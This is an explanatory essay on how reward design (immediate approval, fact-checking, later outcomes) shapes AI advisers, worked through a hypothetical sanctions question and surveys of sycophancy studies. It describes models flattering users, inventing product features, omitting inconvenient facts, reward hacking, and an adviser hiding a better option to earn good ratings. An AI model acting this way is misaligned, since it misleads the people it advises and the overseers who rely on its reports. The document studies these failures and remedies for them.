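# Training AI advisers on later outcomes instead of immediate user approval

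## Three ways to score an adviser's answer

An adviser model is a language model that people use for information or recommendations on decisions they will make themselves. Its developers shape its answers partly by training it on a score, known as the reward. They can base this score on whether the user liked the answer, whether its factual claims are true, or whether later events confirmed it. On many questions, all three scores favour the same answer. They can favour different answers when the user already has a preferred answer and the truth will only emerge months later, as is common when a political leader wants to know whether a policy will work.

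### Training by reward

A language model writes by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next fragment of text and drawing one, so the same question can produce different answers. Training by reward uses this variation. Developers sample several answers to a question, score each one, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less so. They then repeat the process with new questions or the same ones. The score is called the reward, and training raises it whether or not it measures what the developers intended.

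Training of this kind comes late in a model's development, when the model has only learned to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The raw Llama 3.1 405B gives the name George W. Bush and then continues with executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

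Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people's choices between answers. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on example questions with good answers, so that it responds to questions at all. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that set this pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

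P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be picked. If people pick answer A over answer B three times out of four, the fitted reward for A is higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Since the reward model only approximates what people value, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model moves further from its starting point.

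Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one method for the adjustment itself, and it works with any reward. It samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The strength of the push on answer i, called its advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

DeepSeek-AI used this method with 16 sampled answers per question (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only questions that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

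For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model. In Lambert's example, a model has to add up the prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final figure, compare it with 77, and return a reward of 1 or 0. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code on test cases. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has produced large gains. Training on rule-based rewards alone raised the score of DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use learned reward models for such problems because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the answers getting better. For general questions that no program can mark, it used one reward model for helpfulness, trained on preferences, and another for safety. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last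 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. When the minister asks about the effect of sanctions, no program can mark the answer, and it becomes easier to check only once the events are over.

### The sanctions question

In a hypothetical case, a minister who favours sanctions against a rival government asks an adviser model whether they will bring that government to talks within six months. Current evidence supports a probability of about 30%. A candid answer gives that figure and four true facts: the rival's currency reserves are falling, it has entered talks under sanctions once before, those talks took two years to arrange, and an ally is now buying the exports that the sanctions would block. A flattering answer gives only the first two facts and a probability of 70%. The figures below are invented for illustration, except the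 Brier scores, which follow from the two forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for talks, 0 for no talks), so lower is better.

| Way of scoring | Flattering answer (70%) | Candid answer (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval today | preferred in 3 of 4 comparisons | preferred in 1 of 4 |
| Factual claims that check out | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
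| Brier score after six months without talks | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Brier score if talks take place | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The top row is an approval reward, which is based on how a user or rater judges an answer when the model gives it. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would score the flattering answer about 1.1 points above the candid one, and training would make flattering answers more common. The reward does not depend on anything that happens in the following six months. In ordinary RLHF, the judge is more often a hired rater than the minister. A rater may care less about the policy, but knows no more about what will happen in those months. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contrasts this with using a program to check whether answers are correct. If the program scores agreeable answers higher, someone has specified the check badly, whereas a reward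 model may do so because it has accurately learned its raters' preferences.

An experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how far approval can diverge from usefulness. Small models were trained to advise shoppers and rewarded for the shoppers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, but the shoppers' actual benefit fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. One trained model claimed that televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed when none of them did. A larger language model played the shoppers during training, so the experiment is better evidence that rewarding immediate satisfaction can produce bad advice than of how strongly real customers, or ministers, would reward such answers.

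Checking the factual claims would have caught the problem in the television case. In the sanctions case, both answers would get full marks because both contain only true statements. Fact-checking is still an improvement over user approval, because a flattering answer that invented a precedent, say by claiming that the earlier talks began within weeks, would lose points. But it covers only what is already settled, so it can't score the 70% itself. A simple count of true claims also wouldn't penalize the answer for leaving out the ally.

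An outcome reward scores the forecast itself, because it depends on what later happened in the world, whatever anyone thought of the answer. Someone must fix the question's resolution in advance, meaning the moment and the rule by which its true answer is decided. A rule might require an announced meeting between ministers of both governments before a given date, which prevents disputes over whether a phone call between ambassadors counts. If the date passes without talks, the candid answer, with its 30% forecast, scores far better and training reinforces it. If talks do take place, as they should in about three such cases out of ten, the reward goes to the flattering answer, with its 70% forecast. The candid answer's advantage appears only on average. Over ten comparable cases with talks in three, the 30% forecast has an average Brier score of 0.21 and the 70% forecast 0.37, where lower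 is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, designed so that an honest probability does best in expectation.

Developers already train models this way. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated questions from news articles, showed a model only text published before a cutoff date, and used GRPO to reward its probabilities according to what happened afterwards. They trained on 5,120 questions, some of them about politics. The model was only forecasting events, though, and the prompts did not include a minister who hoped for a particular answer.

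### When agreement is sycophancy

The flattering answer is sycophantic, but a loose definition of sycophancy would also include good advice. In their analysis of RLHF, Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the average rate at which a model endorses the user's stance on questions where that stance is false. This measure works for a mistaken calculation but not for the minister's view, which concerns the future and is so far neither true nor false. The minister may also know things that the model does not, from intelligence reports or conversations with the rival's envoys, and a good adviser would take that into account.

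Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, start from the premise that a user's opinion can be evidence, and judge a model's changes of estimate against Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information. The rule can be applied to the minister's opinion with a few assumed numbers. The model starts at 30%, and the minister then says that talks are coming. Suppose that ministers with this kind of access say so in 80% of the cases in which talks follow and in 40% of those in which they do not. The revised probability is

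(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46

Moving from 30% to 46% is therefore reasonable, and moving to 70% overshoots by 24 points. If this minister would predict talks whatever the evidence, because the prediction helps sell the policy, the two percentages are equal and the estimate should stay at 30%.

Sycophancy means moving an answer further towards the user's view than that view justifies as evidence. The excess is hard to measure because nobody can look up how often ministers are right. Atwell and colleagues ask for the model's estimate twice, once with an opinion attributed to an unnamed third party and once with it attributed to the user, and count any extra movement towards the opinion in the second case as sycophantic. This method doesn't require knowing the true answer, so it can be used for policy questions. However, it assumes that the user is no better informed than the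 third party, which may be false when the user is a minister.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, add that an answer must be judged by the support available when the model gives it. An unsupported assertion sometimes turns out true, just as good evidence sometimes points to the wrong conclusion. So if the rival does come to talks, the 70% answer was still sycophantic, even though an outcome reward would have reinforced it.

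Their experiments also show why a low rate of agreement is a poor goal by itself. They gave models factual questions with a claim that contradicted the model's initial answer, and varied who made the claim. When the user made it, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus look like a much better adviser. But when a source described as trustworthy made the claim, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet, even though on half of the questions the claim was correct and the model's first answer was wrong. Some of Opus's apparent independence is a general resistance to changing its answer, which a minister with solid information would also run into.

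The definition does not include a wish to please. In a further test, the researchers told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The questions were multiple-choice, with settled answers, and the models had been told that only correctness counted. A minister's question leaves more room for tone and emphasis, which the test did not cover.

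### What sets political advice apart

Training on outcomes is easiest where questions are plentiful and answers come quickly. R1-Zero was trained on 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, with many questions used more than once. A foreign ministry has few past cases similar enough to its present dispute to learn from. It also waits longer for answers. The forecasts that Turtel and colleagues used resolved within days to several weeks, whereas the minister's question takes six months to resolve and the effects of sanctions can take years to develop.

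The decision can also prevent the forecast from being scored. Turtel and colleagues chose events whose outcomes don't depend on the model, but a minister who reads the 30% estimate may drop the sanctions, and then nobody observes what they would have achieved.

The user also has power over the adviser. Atwell and colleagues count policy advice among the areas where sycophancy is arguably most dangerous, and a minister can encourage sycophancy. A minister who dislikes the candid answer can stop consulting the model, or have the ministry buy a different one, long before the six months are up.

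## Why rewarding approval bends advice towards the user's view

A slight preference for agreeable answers among raters is enough to produce a model that flatters its users, because training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens and how large the effect is.

### How training enlarges a preference

Their analysis treats the last step of RLHF as a compromise between earning a high reward and staying close to the starting model. The compromise has an exact solution. If the starting model gives answer y with probability p₀(y), the trained model gives it with probability

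p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, which grows as developers relax the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dividing by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's view and 0 if it does not, so that the average of g is the rate of agreement. After training, this average equals the starting model's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average leaves a covariance, which is the theorem:

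change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore raises agreement exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have a higher e^(βr) than its other answers. The theorem holds for any behaviour that g can record, regardless of why the behaviour and the reward are related.

In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another. Call the difference between them, multiplied by β, the scaled gap d. A model that agreed with a false view at rate p will then agree at the rate p·e^d / (p·e^d + 1 − p). For a model that starts at 30%, the formula gives these results:

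| Scaled reward gap in favour of agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| −1 | 14% |
| 0 | 30% |
| +1 | 54% |
| +2 | 76% |

The last two rows could describe the same raters. If developers double β, the scaled gap doubles and agreement rises from 54% to 76%, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. The starting rate also matters. If a model endorses a false view 1% of the time before training, a scaled gap of +1 raises that rate only to 2.7%, because there is little agreement for training to amplify.

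Real rewards vary within each group, and the exponential gives extra weight to the highest. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually well argued, earns 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, and weak optimisation (β = 0.1) raises its share from 30% to 31%. At β = 1, the few excellent corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, and agreement falls to 7%. A few exceptionally charming flattering answers could instead increase agreement. The gap between the averages reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only while optimisation is weak.

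### Where the gap comes from

A reward model learns this gap from comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer to the same question. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose they prefer it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They then prefer it in more than half of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the average reward is slightly higher for the correcting answer.

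Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement with a false view. A supportive answer may feel better, even to a rater who doesn't share the view, or the rater may hold the same misconception. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. They did not test this, but if they are right, a ministry that had officials rate answers to their own questions would train a more flattering adviser than one that hired outside raters.

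Their experiments measured how often reward models favour agreement over accuracy. For each factual question, which came with a user's mistaken suggestion or objection, they generated 128 answers, half with an instruction to support the user and half with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human preferences. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Next they had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less often on the rest. This second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

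So approval favoured the correct answer on most of these questions. Raters can often recognise a wrong answer to a trivia question but not a wrong forecast, so approval might favour agreement more often in political advice. The study includes no questions of that kind. The measured gaps may also partly reflect style, since telling a model to support the user makes its tone more encouraging as well as making it agree more.

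The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false view. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the +1 case with β = 1, the penalty is one unit, and agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%. They proved that this correction changes the result of RLHF as little as possible while preventing any increase in agreement, but did not train a model with it. It also leaves the original 30% in place, and developers need to know which views are false and which answers endorse them. For the minister's question, the first is unknown until resolution. The second is hard to detect when the answer flatters by leaving out the ally that is buying the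 rival's exports.

### Yes men

Economists had described the same incentive among human subordinates. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that when a firm relies on subjective evaluation, its attempt to make workers work hard also gives them reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss needs to know some quantity X and already has a rough estimate, B. An employee can investigate and obtain a better estimate, S, which becomes more precise with effort. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the boss can only reward effort by comparing the employee's reported estimate with B. This encourages work, because a careful investigator will usually land closer to B than a lazy one, but it also gives the employee a reason to find out what B is and report something close to it.

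In the sanctions case, suppose an analyst estimates the chance of talks at 30%, the minister says 70%, and the minister's opinion justifies moving to 46%, as calculated earlier. The analyst's best report is 70% if pay depends on closeness to the minister's figure, but 46% if pay depends on the Brier score after six months, because the minister's opinion is then useful only as evidence about the talks. The analyst still has a reason to listen to the minister, but not to move further than the evidence justifies.

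Many jobs lack such a measure. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Discretion and bias in performance evaluation*, observed that most economic work on pay assumed objective measures such as output or sales, while most real pay arrangements involve the judgement of superiors. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disputed this in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that a suitably designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports in this setting, even when evaluation is subjective.

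Another partial remedy, which Overcoming Bias points out, is for the boss in this model to hide the opinion B for as long as possible, since an employee who does not know it cannot copy it. Real bosses tend to announce their views, and a minister who favours sanctions has probably done so in public. The remedy is easier to apply with an adviser model, because an official can put the question neutrally and leave out who is asking. Unlike an employee, a model does not weigh effort against pay, and training changes its answers directly. But in both cases, raters who cannot observe the truth compare the answer with what they already think.

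### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because it judged the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

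The covariance theorem makes this account plausible. In an invented example, the primary reward favours correction by one unit and user feedback favours agreement by two. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the combined reward favours correction by 0.4, and training lowers agreement from 30% to 22%. If its share is 40% and both signals stay the same, the combined reward favours agreement by 0.2, and training raises agreement from 30% to 34%.

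OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive results. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't reveal that training has made it sycophantic, and here user approval was part of both the training reward and the check on the result.

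The episode is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with an otherwise identical version without the thumbs data. It also reported that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Users would then judge the advice later, but their satisfaction may still differ from whether the advice worked, even when they know the consequences.

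### Training for warmth

A model can also become more agreeable without any reward for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had the replies in real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style, with more empathy and validating language but the same intended content. The training set contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages, according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The researchers trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, then tested the models on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

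The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the probability of an error by an average of 7.4 percentage points, including 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and was 11 points when users stated a false belief. Much of that 11-point gap was present even when users expressed no opinion, so the warm models' extra tendency to endorse false beliefs accounts for perhaps 4 points of it.

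Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral, to check whether any retraining would have done the same damage. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models also kept most of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from the warm style, or from something that accompanied it in the rewritten replies.

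These results are about manner, and the training did not involve raters choosing between answers. But they suggest that rewarding approval could indirectly produce sycophancy. Raters might give warm answers one extra unit of reward and be indifferent to whether an answer agrees with the user. If 60% of the starting model's agreeing answers are warm but only 30% of its corrections are, then by the theorem with β = 1, agreement would rise from 30% to 36%. Telling these raters to ignore agreement would not prevent the rise, because they already ignore it.

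### Sycophancy before approval training

If approval rewards were the only cause of sycophancy, it should be absent from base models, which have only learned to continue text. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looked for it at each stage of training, using 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence that named one of the options, such as "I think the answer is B".

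The researchers looked at the probability of each option, not just the final choice. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and option B 10%, and these change to 50% and 30% when the user suggests B. The model keeps its answer, but the odds favouring it over B drop from 8 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. A count of changed answers would miss that influence. It would miss a lot of it in trained models, because the later stages of training made the preferred answer's lead about two to twenty times as large on a logarithmic scale, while accuracy changed much less.

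Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as almost always wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons of wording and source for each lineage on each of four sets of questions, and the difference went in the same direction in the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the effect isn't deference, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In base models, the user's opinion had only modestly more influence than a mention. Later training raised that influence well above a mention's in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly at all in the Llama-3.1 family.

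Giving in to an objection, by contrast, was more common in the released models than in the base models. After a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which contains no argument or alternative answer. The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers, especially those they had held firmly. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Naming a wrong alternative was even more effective. Models that had gone through later training adopted it in 12–52% of cases when it came with the question, and in 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. For most of these models, holding an answer firmly did little to prevent a switch after such a reply.

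Even this second behaviour can't be explained by preference training alone. In the Tülu-3 lineage, the checkpoint trained only to imitate example answers gave in to the bare objection most often, and the next stage, which trained on choices between answers, reduced the tendency. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of each model's training was responsible. In their main tests, they also used fairly small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and checked only the first letter of the answer, so a model that reasons at length before answering might behave differently.

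Released chatbots show a similar sensitivity to status. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* compared chatbots' diagnoses with and without a misleading cue. The accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude fell by 8 to 14.5 points with an ordinary misleading cue and by 19 to 32.5 points with an authoritative one. This comparison is the more worrying one for a minister's adviser, although it doesn't show which stage of training produced the deference.

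### Changing only the reward

Replacing an approval reward with an outcome reward removes one source of pressure towards agreement, but doesn't by itself remove the deference that the model learned in earlier stages. In the two-answer formula, a reward that is neutral between agreement and correction leaves agreement at 30%, and only a reward that favours correction lowers it. An outcome reward should reduce unjustified agreement on average, provided that the training questions include users who state a view. If they are all neutral forecasting questions, the model has no user's view to agree with, so the reward can't reduce unjustified agreement directly. Whether accuracy learned on such questions carries over to conversations with opinionated users needs to be tested.

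A model that gives in nearly every time is also harder to change through rewards. Some of the models that Yao and colleagues tested adopted a named alternative on all or nearly all of their firmest answers. If a model gives in 99% of the time, a scaled gap of one unit in favour of correction lowers this only to 97%. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with equal rewards, and if answers are graded only as right or wrong, about 85% of this model's groups of 16 would contain no correction. Developers would first have to make candid answers more common, for example by adding to the imitation stage conversations in which the assistant keeps a well-supported answer after a bare objection and changes it when the user offers evidence.

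## Asking for the rating after the consequences are known

The smallest change to an approval reward is to ask for the rating later. The person who took the advice, or someone standing in for them, still judges the answer, but only after seeing what it led to. Liang and colleagues, whose simulated shoppers grew more satisfied as their purchases got worse, proposed this remedy. Real consequences take time to appear, and giving people bad advice to collect training data would harm them, so the researchers' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates the consequences.

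### Foresight and hindsight value

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out. Liang and colleagues call the benefit that the person expects at that moment the foresight value. The hindsight value is the benefit expected by a model of the world that has not taken the adviser's words into account. In simplified form:

foresight value = sum over s of b(s | advice) × U(s, action)

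hindsight value = sum over s of w(s) × U(s, action)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and U is the benefit of the user's action in that state. After hearing the advice, the user assigns each state the probability b, while the world model assigns it the probability w. Advice can change the action in both formulas, as intended, but it can change the probabilities only in the first.

In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two sets had it, at $1,860 and $1,438, and the listing for a third, at $1,010, did not state its resolution. A model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. The claim raised the foresight value because the customer expected a bargain, but it did not change the television's resolution. A model trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set. If the world model is accurate,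 an adviser can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better choice.

### The training procedure

Liang and colleagues collected their training data in these steps:

1. The adviser model answers a simulated customer's questions about three products. It has a table of their prices and features, while the customer has to ask about the features.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
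3. The simulator reveals the outcome. Under partial hindsight, the customer learns only whether the purchase has the required feature. Under oracle hindsight, the customer gets the full information.
4. The customer compares visits to two shops, each with its own chatbot, and picks the more satisfactory one.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of advice more probable.

A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters simulated the customer and the world, and two smaller Llama models were the advisers. The large model made all 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. To check how well its judgments matched people's, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. But ten matches out of ten would be unsurprising even if the true rate of agreement were 80%, and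 a majority vote hides disagreement between individuals.

In step 3, the simulator must not see the conversation, because even base models defer to claims in their prompt, as the previous section described. A simulator that had read the false claim that the $1,010 set has 8K might describe a customer enjoying an 8K picture, which would raise the hindsight value too. Without the conversation, the simulator may still make mistakes, but the adviser's wording can't cause them. In a test that used the adviser's own 7-billion-parameter model as the simulator, the simulator was less accurate, but the customers' average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, compared with −0.71 after training on immediate ratings.

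The customer still remembers the conversation when giving the rating, so a charming answer can still raise the rating somewhat, even though charm can't change the outcome.

### What hindsight changed

A customer's benefit is scored as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the $1,860 television would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. After training on immediate ratings, the smaller adviser received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' benefit was −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18.

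The researchers repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and online courses. Training on immediate ratings again raised users' satisfaction and reduced the real benefit to them, while training on hindsight ratings improved the benefit. In all three settings, a user with a fixed requirement chooses among three options from a hidden table, so they are closer to three versions of one test than to three independent tests.

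The study with real people involved 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios. Half consulted an adviser trained on immediate ratings, and the other half consulted one trained with partial hindsight. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which determined the regret rate.

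| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no real difference between the advisers, and might have picked the worse one. Their second ratings differed by more than a point. But the delay in this study was a few moments in a five-minute session, the participants were not spending their own money, and the new information was a plain fact about a product. The result shows that people correct their ratings when given such a fact, but it is harder to know whether a minister would do so two years into a sanctions policy.

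Liang and colleagues also found that training on shopping alone made a model more accurate on general tests of factual errors and slightly less sycophantic on another benchmark. In a failure they report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The adviser trained with partial hindsight said the $950 one was the only suitable option. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain.

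Partial hindsight can't penalize this omission, because the customer learns nothing about the products they didn't buy. Similarly, a minister who imposes sanctions may find out what they achieved, but not what an offer of trade would have achieved. An adviser could therefore earn good late ratings by recommending a tolerable policy and keeping quiet about a better one.

### Later judgements in real use

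Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They used a language model to flag conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. But they did so much less often than average when there were signs that they had already acted on the advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it.

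Some of that reversal comes from the method, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret among other signs, and people who say they regret something seldom approve of it. The study also compared different conversations, without a second rating from the same user. Actions of this kind appeared in 0.018% of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The true rate is probably higher, because Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation by itself, and a user with regrets may never come back to tell the chatbot.

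Their other group is more troubling for training on late ratings. In 0.048% of the sampled conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief with the assistant's help. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of it, but most still held the belief. In the data with ratings, these conversations got a thumbs up more often than average. The shoppers corrected themselves because the researchers told them what was in the product table, but nobody told these users that their beliefs were false. A minister who relies on the adviser model to learn how the sanctions are going could end up in a similar position.

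Studies that ask users again days or weeks later give mixed results. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people were more willing to recommend a goal-setting chatbot than a control activity, by 0.86 standard deviations immediately afterward and 0.32 two weeks later. Responses to a chatbot for people getting over a breakup changed less. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 61.7% of its users reported a sudden insight during the session, and 55.7% of those who answered a week later still reported one, compared with about a fifth of the control group both times.

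The appeal of flattery can also last. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks, some of whom discussed personal topics with an AI while others used none. Users of a sycophantic AI were still more willing to seek advice from friends and family than from AI, but by a smaller margin than users of a neutral AI. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It came mainly from feeling understood, and there was no sign that greater certainty played a part. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but a later rating may just measure the same pleasure again if users have learned nothing new about whether the advice was good.

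Another option is to ask people how they are doing instead of what they think of the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, in which participants discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of these, 75% later reported following its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. If they had asked only whether people followed the advice, the high rate could easily have been mistaken for success. The trial could test whether the advice helped because it had a comparison group, which a government lacks when it adopts a single policy for a whole country.

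### Simulating a sanctions policy

Applying RLHS to the minister's question requires a simulator that can predict what sanctions would do. Suppose the minister values sanctions that lead to talks at +1, sanctions that don't at −1, and no sanctions at 0. If the chance of talks under sanctions is q, imposing sanctions is worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average. A minister who trusts the adviser will impose them if the adviser puts the chance of talks above 50%. The table compares the flattering forecast with the candid one.

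| | Flattering answer (70%) | Candid answer (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's decision | sanctions | no sanctions |
| Foresight value | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hindsight value if the simulator puts talks at 30% | −0.4 | 0 |
| Hindsight value if the simulator puts talks at 70% | 0.4 | 0 |

The hindsight rating reverses the immediate one if the simulator is accurate, but not if it overrates sanctions. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt doesn't help, because the adviser didn't cause the error. Training would even reward an adviser for saying 70% when it could have given the correct 30%, because the false figure leads the minister to choose sanctions, which the simulator overrates.

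This problem could hardly arise in the shopping experiments, because a table specified which products had which features. Using a weaker simulator there tested the effect of errors about product facts, not the effect of a mistaken theory of how governments respond to pressure. Two language models could easily share such a theory if they had learned from the same newspapers and histories. If the adviser and the simulator are the same model, they will share it almost by definition.

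The length of the simulation matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that cutting off the consequences after N steps changes the difference in value between two courses of action by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results of a single step. The bound shrinks quickly if γ is small. A shopper knows almost everything that matters once the television arrives. For a policy whose effects last for years, γ is close to 1. If each month counts 1% less than the month before, the first six months carry only about 6% of the total weight, so a simulation that ends with the announcement of talks would leave out most of what the sanctions do. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture long processes with several stages.

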